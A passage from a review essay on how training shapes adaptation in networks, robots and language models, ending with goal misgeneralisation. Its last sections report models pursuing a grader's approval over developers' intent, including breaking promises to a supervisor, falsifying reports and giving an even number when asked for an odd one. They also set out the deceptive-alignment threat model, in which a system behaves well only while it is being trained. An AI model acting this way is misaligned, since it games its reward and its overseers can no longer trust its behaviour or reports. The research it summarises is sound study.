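If a is 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets makes the switch take four times as long. The model therefore predicts that the time to the switch should grow more than proportionally with the number of urns, and in the experiments it did. Enough variety among tasks may postpone the switch indefinitely. Wider networks memorised more, and across three kinds of task, the model's predicted balance between the two strategies correlated with the networks' behaviour at 0.98 or higher.

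Ku and colleagues say this approach cannot easily explain why networks change strategy during training. That seems too harsh, because the complexity penalty has much the same effect as their acquisition cost. The main difference is that Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity from the compressed size of a program for each strategy, while Ku and colleagues measure how quickly a network acquires the strategy.

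*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve competition between strategies. It proposes that the generalising solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one. A network learning to memorise its training tasks reaches the simplified version first, so it generalises because it has not yet fitted its training data closely. This could explain why networks generalise before they memorise, but it does not by itself explain the reverse order that Ku and colleagues found with waves.

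### Evidence from language models

The experiments on characters, waves and urns used small networks and artificial data. Language models offer a partial check. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) studied induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Marie" was followed by "Curie" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie".

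Researchers trained 60 small language models on text generated from the word-pair statistics of web pages. They varied how often words recurred and how reliably a recurring word was followed by the same word as before. Induction heads formed only when the combination of frequency and reliability was high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed when recurring words made up 10% of the text and 90% of them had the same successor as before. They did not form when recurring words made up 90% of the text and 10% of them had the same successor, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs. According to the researchers' fitted formula, the required reliability is about 37% if recurring words make up 10% of the text, and about 89% if they make up 1%.

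This is close to a test of cue reliability in language models, and the result matches the evolutionary argument's prediction. Among models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, size did not affect when induction heads formed. But induction heads account for only part of in-context learning, and other researchers attribute the ability to learn a task from examples mainly to different components.

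Larger language models also acquire easy strategies before better ones. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, small models tended to name the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to name whichever came first, or last, in the question, and finally they compared the areas. They never reached this last stage if worked comparisons made up less than about 0.1% of the training data, and they skipped the middle stage if the share was 1%. The same sequence appeared in OLMo-2, an openly published family of models with up to 32 billion adjustable numbers, though not every model went through every stage on every question. The study supports the point about the order of strategies, but it does not show in-context learning fading,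 because the questions test stored knowledge.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that language models store less in their weights and rely more on their input when the surrounding text is informative during training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examines further training of a language model with examples in its input. When all the examples were similar to the question, the model was more likely to simply copy their answers. With random examples, or a mix of similar and contrasting ones, copying declined and in-weights or in-context learning replaced it. A cue can therefore be so convenient during training that the model learns little more than to copy it.

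Real language models probably combine the two kinds of learning. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) points out that a model cannot memorise every long sequence of words, but can store which words tend to follow one another at short range and use the current text to decide how much weight to give each earlier word. A model that works this way does not switch from one strategy to the other at a single point.

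### Where the biological parallel fails

Ku and colleagues argue that evolution and training both favour whichever source of information is more reliable. They do not claim that the underlying mechanisms are alike.

Evolution and network training differ most in what carries over from one task to the next. In Ku and colleagues' experiments, the correct answer to each query directly changes the weights the network uses in later tasks. Animals do not pass on what they learn in this way, so only the network can store a stable answer without a suitable mutation.

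A transformer that learns from labelled examples also takes no risks, because the examples arrive in its input whatever it does, and it cannot go hungry or die while learning which answer is right. In this respect it is more like a water flea detecting a predator's chemicals than a forager sampling food. Lange and Sprekeler's agents are closer to foraging animals, because each exploratory pull uses up part of their lifetime and usually loses money, but they do not compete for survival in a population.

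Ku and colleagues compare the fading of in-context learning to genetic assimilation, in which a trait comes to appear without its original trigger. The comparison is loose because the later strategy in the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues still needed the right label in the input, as if Waddington's flies had continued to need some of the heat. Wurgaft and colleagues' memorising networks likewise need some balls as input before they can identify the urn.

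Ku and colleagues also ask whether early in-context learning helps a transformer acquire stored solutions later, as the Baldwin effect would suggest. The clearest evidence so far is of help in the opposite direction. In Singh and colleagues' networks, parts that develop for the later strategy, which relies more on stored knowledge, make it easier for in-context learning to appear.

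## How far beyond its training does an adaptive machine keep adapting?

A machine can keep adapting after its training ends, but that training shapes how it adapts. Lange and Sprekeler's maze agents, for example, did not start exploring when given longer lives than they had trained for. How far a machine can adapt depends largely on how varied its training was and on whether the new conditions share structure with the old ones. A machine trained too narrowly often treats a new situation as if it were the most similar one from its training.

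### Robots that rewire as they drive

Some of the earliest direct comparisons between plastic and fixed controllers used small wheeled robots. Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000) described a robot that had to drive to a spot below a black stripe on the wall, which switched on a lamp at the other end of the arena, and then go and stay under the lamp. Its fitness was the share of its 50-second life that it spent under the lit lamp.

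A network of 12 artificial neurons and 144 connections steered the robot. In fixed controllers, the genes set the strength of each connection for life. In plastic controllers, the connections started at small random strengths, and the genes specified how they would change. The simplest of the four available rules was

change in w = rate × (1 − w) × x × y,

where w is the strength of a connection and x and y are the activities of the two neurons it joins. The connection therefore grows when both neurons are active together. Researchers call such rules Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The robot received no reward signal during its life, so its connections changed only in response to what its sensors and neurons were doing.

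The best plastic controllers reached a fitness of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the best fixed ones and about 0.75 for a person steering the robot by hand. Plastic controllers also needed only 40 generations to match what fixed ones achieved in more than 100. Controllers whose connection strengths changed randomly instead scored only 0.1–0.2. When each neuron's connections could evolve to be either fixed or plastic, plastic ones became more common over the generations.

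In *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano then tested the evolved controllers in new conditions. The controllers had all evolved with white walls, so one test used grey and black walls, which reflect less infrared light and which the robot's sensors therefore detect later. Plastic controllers still completed the task, with somewhat lower scores, but none of the fixed ones did. The researchers also moved the controllers to a larger robot with six wheels and longer-range sensors. The plastic controllers performed almost as well as before, while the fixed ones drove in loops and often got stuck against walls. Moving the stripe and lamp reduced fitness by about 25% for plastic controllers and 65% for fixed ones.

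These tests all used conditions outside the range in which the controllers had evolved. But the stripe still marked the switch and the lamp still marked the place to stay, so none of the tests changed the outcome of following a familiar cue. A controller without a reward signal could not have detected such a change.

Plasticity may not explain the whole difference. The plastic controllers had one gene per neuron, or 60 bits in total, while the fixed ones had one per connection, or 720 bits. A shorter genome limits complexity, and Kouvaris and colleagues found in simulated gene networks that such limits can help a design generalise. The researchers could not give the fixed controllers the short genome, because all the connections into a neuron would then have had the same strength, and controllers of that kind scored zero.

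The plastic robots needed their connection strengths to change. One of them never completed the task when the researchers froze its connections, even at their average strengths. When free to change, its connections shifted as it reached the switch and again as it reached the lamp, and its attraction to the stripe disappeared once the lamp was on. Floreano and Urzelai call this adaptation rather than learning because they had no evidence that the robots acquired lasting skills.

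### Walking with an unfamiliar injury

Twenty years later, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, tried a similar approach on a much larger network, which controlled a simulated four-legged walker. Each of its 12,288 connections had its own rule,

change in w = η × (Axy + Bx + Cy + D),

and evolution set the five numbers η, A, B, C and D separately for each connection. The connections again started at random strengths, and the walker again received no reward during its life.

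Both plastic and fixed networks trained on an intact body and on one with a damaged right front leg. The researchers then damaged the left front leg instead. The best networks travelled these average distances:

| Body | Plastic network | Fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (used in training) | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Damaged right front leg (used in training) | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Damaged left front leg (new) | 452 | 68 |

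The fixed network was better on both familiar bodies but could barely move with the new injury. Whether plasticity is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the new injury occurs. Suppose a walker has the new injury on a share p of its outings and is otherwise intact. The plastic network travels further on average only if

p × (452 − 68) > (1 − p) × (1,604 − 1,051),

which means that p must be above 59%. If the walker has to get home every time, though, even a rare injury could be a good reason to prefer the plastic network.

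The figures come from the best networks of a single evolutionary run. Plastic networks varied greatly in how well they handled the new injury, and Najarro and Risi do not know why some generalised and others did not. None of the fixed networks generalised to it in any run. The injury was only slightly outside the training range, since it was the mirror image of one the networks had trained on.

*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) found a similar trade-off with more training injuries. The walkers trained with an intact body and with damage to either front leg, and were then tested with damage to a rear leg. Fixed networks did significantly better on the training bodies, while plastic ones did better on the new injuries. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plasticity either, because the two kinds of network used different training methods and the plastic ones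 trained for six times as many steps.

Plastic controllers can sometimes cope with more serious damage. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025), a robot kept walking despite two kinds of damage that were not part of its training. It walked at about 5 centimetres per second when researchers locked all the joints of one leg, and at about 4 when they locked both front legs.

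### Training on a wider range

The wheeled robots evolved in one arena, and the walkers trained on two or three bodies. Training a machine on many more conditions can make new conditions less different from those it trained on.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a controller at OpenAI entirely in simulation, then used it on a real five-fingered hand. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the challenge was to track the cube and make the turns with one hand. A simulation never matches a real hand exactly. In the team's earlier model, for example, two joints of each finger moved by roughly the same amount, but in the real hand one bent before the other. The cube was also hard to simulate because its parts rub together and deform slightly.

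The team improved the simulation and used automatic domain randomisation, in which a program generates simulations with different physical properties and appearances, and widens the range as training goes on. The controller was a recurrent network, so it could adjust to whichever simulation it was in. For instance, if the cube slipped more than usual, such a network could grip it more firmly for the next few moves.

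Akkaya and colleagues found "clear signs" that the controller learned during use. They attribute this learning to the network's memory combined with training on an ever-wider range of simulations. The real hand differed from every simulation, but domain randomisation is meant to make reality resemble one more case within the training range. The controller's success on the real hand is therefore better evidence that broad training works than that the controller can adapt far outside that range.

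DeepMind's agent AdA trained on a large pool of tasks in a simulated world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared it with human players on 30 new hand-written tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human players', especially over the first few attempts. AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks. Because the tasks came from a familiar world, the result shows fast adaptation within a very broad range, but not how AdA would cope in a world with different rules.

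### A learning rule that transfers

Researchers can train the rule agents learn by, instead of training an agent to adapt. In reinforcement learning, this rule determines how an agent's weights change in response to its experience, including its rewards. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used meta-learning to find such a rule automatically.

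The first version, Disco57, was developed by training on 57 Atari video games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games. It also worked on three benchmarks it had not trained on: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. A second version, Disco103, was trained on a larger and more varied set of environments and performed better. Because the number and variety of environments increased together, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

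This test is outside the training range, but it is easier in one important way. A walker with a new injury has to adjust within one short life, while an agent that uses the discovered rule can train at length in the new game, with that game's own rewards. The rule only has to give the agent a good way of finding a strategy for NetHack, so it doesn't need to contain one. The agent should also be able to handle familiar-looking scenes with different payoffs, provided that it trains on the new rewards.

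### Why a learner can mistake a new task for an old one

Studying in-context learning in transformers can show more precisely why adaptation fails. Training gives the network something like a prior, which is the probability a learner assigns to each possible task before it sees any examples. If the prior assigns no probability to the true task, more examples may only raise the probability of a wrong one.

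Suppose a network sees pairs of numbers related by

y = w × x + noise,

and has to work out the slope w. In every training task, the slope was either 1 or 3, equally often. The best strategy for that training is to give each slope a weight proportional to

exp(−sum of squared errors / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and then take the weighted average of the two slopes.

This learner gets a task with a slope of 5 wrong, because 5 is not one of the slopes it can infer. If the first example is x = 1, y = 5, a slope of 1 misses by 4 and a slope of 3 misses by 2. With σ² = 0.25, their weights are e⁻³² and e⁻⁸, so the odds favour a slope of 3 by about 26 billion to one. The learner therefore predicts 6 for x = 2, when the right answer is 10. Ten more examples like the first would push the odds even further towards 3.

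A learner whose prior covers every slope would do better. If it expects slopes to follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1, its best estimate is

w = sum of (x × y) / (sum of x² + σ²).

This method is called ridge regression. After one example it estimates a slope of 5/1.25 = 4, and after ten identical ones it estimates 50/10.25, or about 4.9. The learner starts with a bias towards small slopes, but more examples can overcome it.

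### How many training tasks are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these learners a transformer resembles. Their tasks had eight unknown coefficients instead of one slope, and the network saw up to 16 examples. They varied the number of different tasks in training, then tested the network on new tasks.

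With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the learner limited to those tasks. It did very well on them and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and with enough tasks it solved new ones almost as well as possible.

The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks by giving the network more examples of each task. Below the threshold, the extra examples made the network rely more on the tasks it had memorised. Above it, they made the network's predictions more like ridge regression, even though memorising the training tasks would have produced lower training error. A grid of 32,768 tasks would have fewer than four values for each of the eight coefficients, so the network was doing more than looking up the nearest task on a dense list.

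The number of tasks needed also grew slowly as the problem became harder, roughly doubling each time the number of coefficients doubled, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Smaller networks had lower thresholds, perhaps because they had less capacity to memorise. Training small networks for four times as long did not move the threshold, so insufficient training probably does not explain it.

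More data from the same few tasks can therefore make a network worse at new ones. But this test involves only the mildest kind of novelty. Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same bell curve as the training tasks, although they describe the two as fundamentally different, so a network that solves the new tasks has filled in gaps within a familiar range.

### Crossing the edge of the training range

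Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a region of tasks out of training. They represented each task as an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. All the training arrows lay within a chosen angle of a central direction, like points within a certain distance of the North Pole. The researchers then tested the trained networks on arrows all the way to the opposite pole.

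When the training angle was below about 120°, networks did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did equally well in every direction. An ideal learner that considers only the training region could not do this, because its best guess for an outside task is the nearest task inside. If two arrows are an angle θ apart, using one in place of the other gives an average squared error of

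2 − 2 cos θ.

With a training angle of 120°, the nearest training arrow to the opposite pole is 60° away, so the ideal learner's error at that pole is 1, while the transformers' error was close to zero. The transformers generalised because they fitted their training range less closely than they could have.

The untrained region was smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of them. In three dimensions, it contains only 75%, yet Goddard and colleagues found nearly the same threshold, so the share of tasks in the training range can't fully explain it. The threshold was also the same in networks with two, three and ten layers, but rose to about 135° when the examples were noisy.

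Specialisation also had an advantage. With only a few examples of a familiar task, networks with a narrow training range predicted better than a standard general method did, because their strong assumptions made up for the missing evidence. The fixed walker had a similar advantage on familiar bodies, although it did not learn from examples.

Both the angle and the number of tasks mattered. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed even on new tasks from the same region. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow region could learn new tasks there but not elsewhere. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide region could learn tasks in any direction.

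### New combinations of familiar functions

The tasks at the opposite pole were still straight-line relationships, and their inputs came from the same range as in training, which helps explain how a general method could work there. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which transformers failed because the inputs had shifted, or because the new task arrows were at right angles to all the training arrows.

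In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and waves. It could identify the kind of function from a few examples and then predict new points well. Having to choose between the two kinds barely reduced its accuracy.

The researchers then added a line and a wave together. When one dominated the sum, the network made reasonable predictions by treating the sum as that kind of function. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and did not fit the examples. A network trained only on lines did better in one sense, since it roughly found the best straight line through the points.

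The circuits that Parter and colleagues evolved could adapt readily to new combinations of familiar parts, but they had evolved under changing goals that repeatedly required them to recombine such parts. The transformer's training had only required it to choose between a line and a wave. A task that combines two familiar parts is therefore still unfamiliar if training never rewarded combining them.

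Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested the network on waves with unusual frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 made up about 100 of a billion training examples. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. So a network may not learn to handle a condition within its training range if examples of that condition are too rare.

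One possible remedy is to make unusual tasks more common in training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that distributions with more extreme tasks help a network identify the right task when conditions shift, but make it generalise less well when training data are limited.

### What theory can guarantee

Several mathematical results fit these experiments. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the extra error on a new set of tasks is at most

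a constant × the distance between the training tasks and the new ones.

The distance, called the Wasserstein distance, is roughly how far the training tasks would have to move, on average, to become the new ones. If every slope increased by 2, the distance would be 2. The result limits how much harm small shifts can do, but it does not imply that large shifts must do great harm. Goddard and colleagues' networks coped well with tasks at the opposite pole.

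*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, diverse training can enable a transformer to learn a task that had no chance of appearing in training. The proof changes only the task, not the inputs. Diversity also speeds up training in this model, but only if the tasks share some structure.

A single learner can both recognise old tasks and learn new ones. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict rolls of biased dice. For a familiar die, a network's internal activity was a weighted mixture of patterns, one for each training die. Each pattern's weight matched the probability that its die had produced the rolls so far. For an unfamiliar die, the network could instead use the observed frequency of each face, which it represented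 in largely separate directions of its internal activity.

The second ability emerged only when training included enough different dice. Most possible dice are not mixtures of any three training dice, because a six-sided die has five independent probabilities, while mixtures of three dice can vary in only two independent ways, since their weights must add up to 1. Yan and colleagues prove a related result, that a network cannot accurately predict a sufficiently varied set of new tasks if its internal activity stays too close to the patterns for old ones.

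### From small transformers to language models

These thresholds are difficult to apply to language models. Researchers can count the tasks in a regression experiment, but they have no agreed way to divide a huge collection of text into tasks or measure how far apart those tasks are. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment in a form closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens, the units that language models process, but they could not get the training error low enough for a useful test.

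Yan and colleagues found some of the same internal structure in pretrained language models. In 12 models, information about the current task was concentrated in the middle layers. In one model that had to infer a persona from the text, the weight it gave internally to each possible persona changed with the evidence much as the weights on the dice had. But this second test involved recognising one of several known possibilities, so it provides little evidence about how well a language model learns something unlike anything in its training.

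When a language model solves an unusual problem from a few examples, it may have learned the task from those examples or recognised a similar one from training. Raventós and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by comparing a network's predictions with those of two ideal learners, but for most language tasks researchers cannot calculate what either ideal learner would do.

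## When the ability to adapt carries over to new conditions, does the intended goal carry over too?

A machine that copes well with new conditions does not always pursue the goal its designers intended. Some agents lose their skill, as Najarro and Risi's fixed walkers did when they could barely move with an unfamiliar injury. Others keep the skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Cape gannets that expertly follow fishing boats to food that is bad for their chicks are caught in a similar problem, known as an evolutionary trap. A capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about bad outcomes that an unskilled agent, which can do harm only by accident, would never reach.

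### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them.

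During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues think that going right was easier to learn.

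This failure can be hard to see from the score alone, because an agent can pick up a coin in passing. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, even though it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of them. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

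In this game the remedy was cheap. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Suppose an agent that always runs right picks up such a coin 55% of the time. It then misses the coin in

0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

of all training levels, or fewer than one in a hundred. That costs it only 0.09 points per level on average, but training can act on even a small difference if it is consistent. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the random placement did not even have to cover the whole level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% learned to find coins everywhere.

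So the kind of variety matters as well as the amount. The original training levels varied a great deal in layout, which gave the agents a skill that worked in new levels. But training could distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the right-hand end only if the coin's position varied too.

Tasks differ in how much of the right variety they need. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

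### Which goal did the agents learn?

In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow line. When then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape and not colour. The training reward was correct, but it did not determine which of the two mattered.

An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to its goal. In a game with keys and chests, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

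The substitute goal an agent has learned is not always clear, and different parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had a "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead, and an "actor", which chose the moves. The critic had learned to favour the wall at the end of a level. Its estimates were much higher there than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor had learned to go right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

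A badly confused agent might only look purposeful, so saying that it has a "goal" needs some justification. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some goal, intended or not, or it was following a rule with no goal. The case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward but a goal explains its path better.

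They checked this definition in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new place. The method is hard to use in a complicated environment because there are far too many possible goals to consider. It also concerns only behaviour, so it does not imply that the agent represents a goal internally, let alone wants anything.

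### Does varied training produce systems that search?

The CoinRun agents may have learned little more than a habit. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might also produce systems with objectives in a stronger sense, meaning that they search through possible actions for one that does well by some criterion. A system that faces only a few situations can store a good response to each, but if it faces a great many, training may favour search.

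The reasoning resembles a budget. Suppose training can make 1,000 units of improvement, divided equally among P kinds of task. A system that stores separate responses gets 1,000/P units for each task. Suppose also that 100 of those units would build a search procedure worth 10 units on every task. A system that has this procedure gets

10 + 900/P

units per task. With five kinds of task, storing responses is better, by 200 to 190. With ten, the two designs are equal. With 1,000, search wins by 10.9 to 1.

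Training responds to what a system does, so it will keep any search criterion that selects good actions in the training environment. In CoinRun, training would have kept either a search for the coin or a search for the right-hand wall. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective that designers train on from the one a trained system uses in its search, and warn that the two can differ. The case that worries them most is deceptive alignment, in which the system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its own objective.

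Evidence for the opening step is mixed. Raventós and colleagues' transformers moved from memorised tasks to a general method once there were enough tasks. But that method resembled ridge regression, a formula for fitting data, which it would be odd to call the network's own goal. Variety is not always enough, since Lange and Sprekeler's agents settled on a fixed rule when life was too short for exploration to be worthwhile. Langosco and colleagues also stress that goal misgeneralisation can occur without search, and that their experiments do not show a network learning to search.

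### When the substitute goal is the grader's approval

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two are as hard to tell apart as running to the coin and running right.

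Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They did not simply tell a model what the grader prefers, because a capable model may suspect a test. They trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages, written as though the claim were true. One copy of the model read that the grader prefers a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, while the developer's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

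gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them.

If a model used double quotes 70% of the time in one case and 30% in the other, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The two authorities need to have opposing preferences because, when early trials described only one authority's preference, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it.

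The researchers applied this measure to four stages of a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, so the later stages were not just more responsive to authorities in general.

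They then used honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents described | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

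At the early stage, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing the task. At the late stage they were nearly 70 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The late model's honesty thus depended heavily on whether it took honesty to be what the grader rewarded. (Both sets of documents lowered the early model's rate of promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.)

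There are good reasons to trust the measure, though it is not perfect. Højmark and colleagues tested it on versions of another model that they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it always identified the authority that each version had been trained to please. But on three other kinds of test, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, as the original model had. In the o3 run, the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results also come from unfinished models, which OpenAI had not yet given any safety training.

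*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a blunter example. The researchers asked a late-stage model for a random odd number, but included what looked like stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

The remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work here. Designers could move the coin away from the wall so that an agent that ran to the wall lost reward. Developers cannot separate the grader's approval from the reward, because the grader assigns the reward. If they correct the grader's mistakes, a reward-seeking model can follow the corrected grader and still score as well as a model that does what they intend. More varied training would therefore not discourage reward-seeking, which would show up only where the grader is absent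 or wrong.

### Why variety might even favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody set out to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and relative success.

Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and a round of training makes those answers 1.2 times as common and the others 0.8 times as common. The covariance is 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%.

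In a small artificial example, the reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. A trait that did not affect the reward still became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. It could not spread if no action had it at the start. The open genes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation spread in much the same way, because they happened to be in the genome of an early winner.

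Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The fixed training budget helps explain this. If training covers ten times as many environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets a tenth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards gets practice in all of them.

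*Physics of RL* offers a similar hypothesis based on a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking dominated by the end if there was enough variety, however unlikely it was at the start. Each tenfold reduction in its initial probability required increasing the variety by a roughly constant factor.

This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' claim that variety favours general strategies over stored responses. It gives less support to the claim that the general strategy will have the wrong goal. Arithmetic also helps in many environments, and so would sincerely trying to do what users ask, if graders reward it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any will arise.

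The o3 results also don't test the prediction about variety. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of a single training run, so they can show that reward-seeking grew with more training, but not whether a narrower set of tasks would have produced less of it. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on few environments and others on many, then measure the gap in each.

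### Did human goals drift from what evolution selected?

People often support the case for goal misgeneralisation with an example from biology. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. It gave people hunger, fear of pain, sexual desire and a brain that learns under the influence of these drives, but not a desire to maximise their number of descendants. People now use contraception to satisfy sexual desire without having children, even though selection favoured that desire because it led to children.

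Steven Byrnes reviews the resulting dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. One side is represented by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that skills carry over to new conditions more readily than goals do, because the world corrects mistaken beliefs. A person who is wrong about how rockets work will see the rocket fail, but nothing comparable happens to a person who wants the wrong thing. Soares adds that when humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to have sex for the sake of their genes. He expects something similar in AI, the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.

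Kaj Sotala replies that nothing drifted. He argues that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a target that people were supposed to pursue. In his view, selection produced particular drives that people still follow, such as liking sweet food, eating when they are hungry and enjoying sex.

Sotala is right that selection has no aims, so people have not literally failed to meet any. But this reply is less reassuring about machines, because engineers do have aims. A CoinRun agent also keeps doing what it learned in training, which is to run right, but its designers wanted it to get the coin. Both sides can accept that the human case shows a drive can persist in a new environment without producing its usual result.

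Langosco and colleagues draw a limited comparison with evolution. A distant goal such as leaving many descendants is hard to learn from, while food gives frequent feedback. They cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a substitute for it. A substitute goal may therefore be best for the training conditions, even if it fails in later ones.

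Others think evolution has done rather well by its own standard. Byrnes attributes to Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace the argument that humans have not died out, that most still want children, and that their descendants might one day settle other planets. But birth rates in most countries are now too low to keep the population steady, and hardly anyone pays to be a sperm donor. The argument is difficult to settle because it depends on what would count as success, and evolution has no stated goal to check against.

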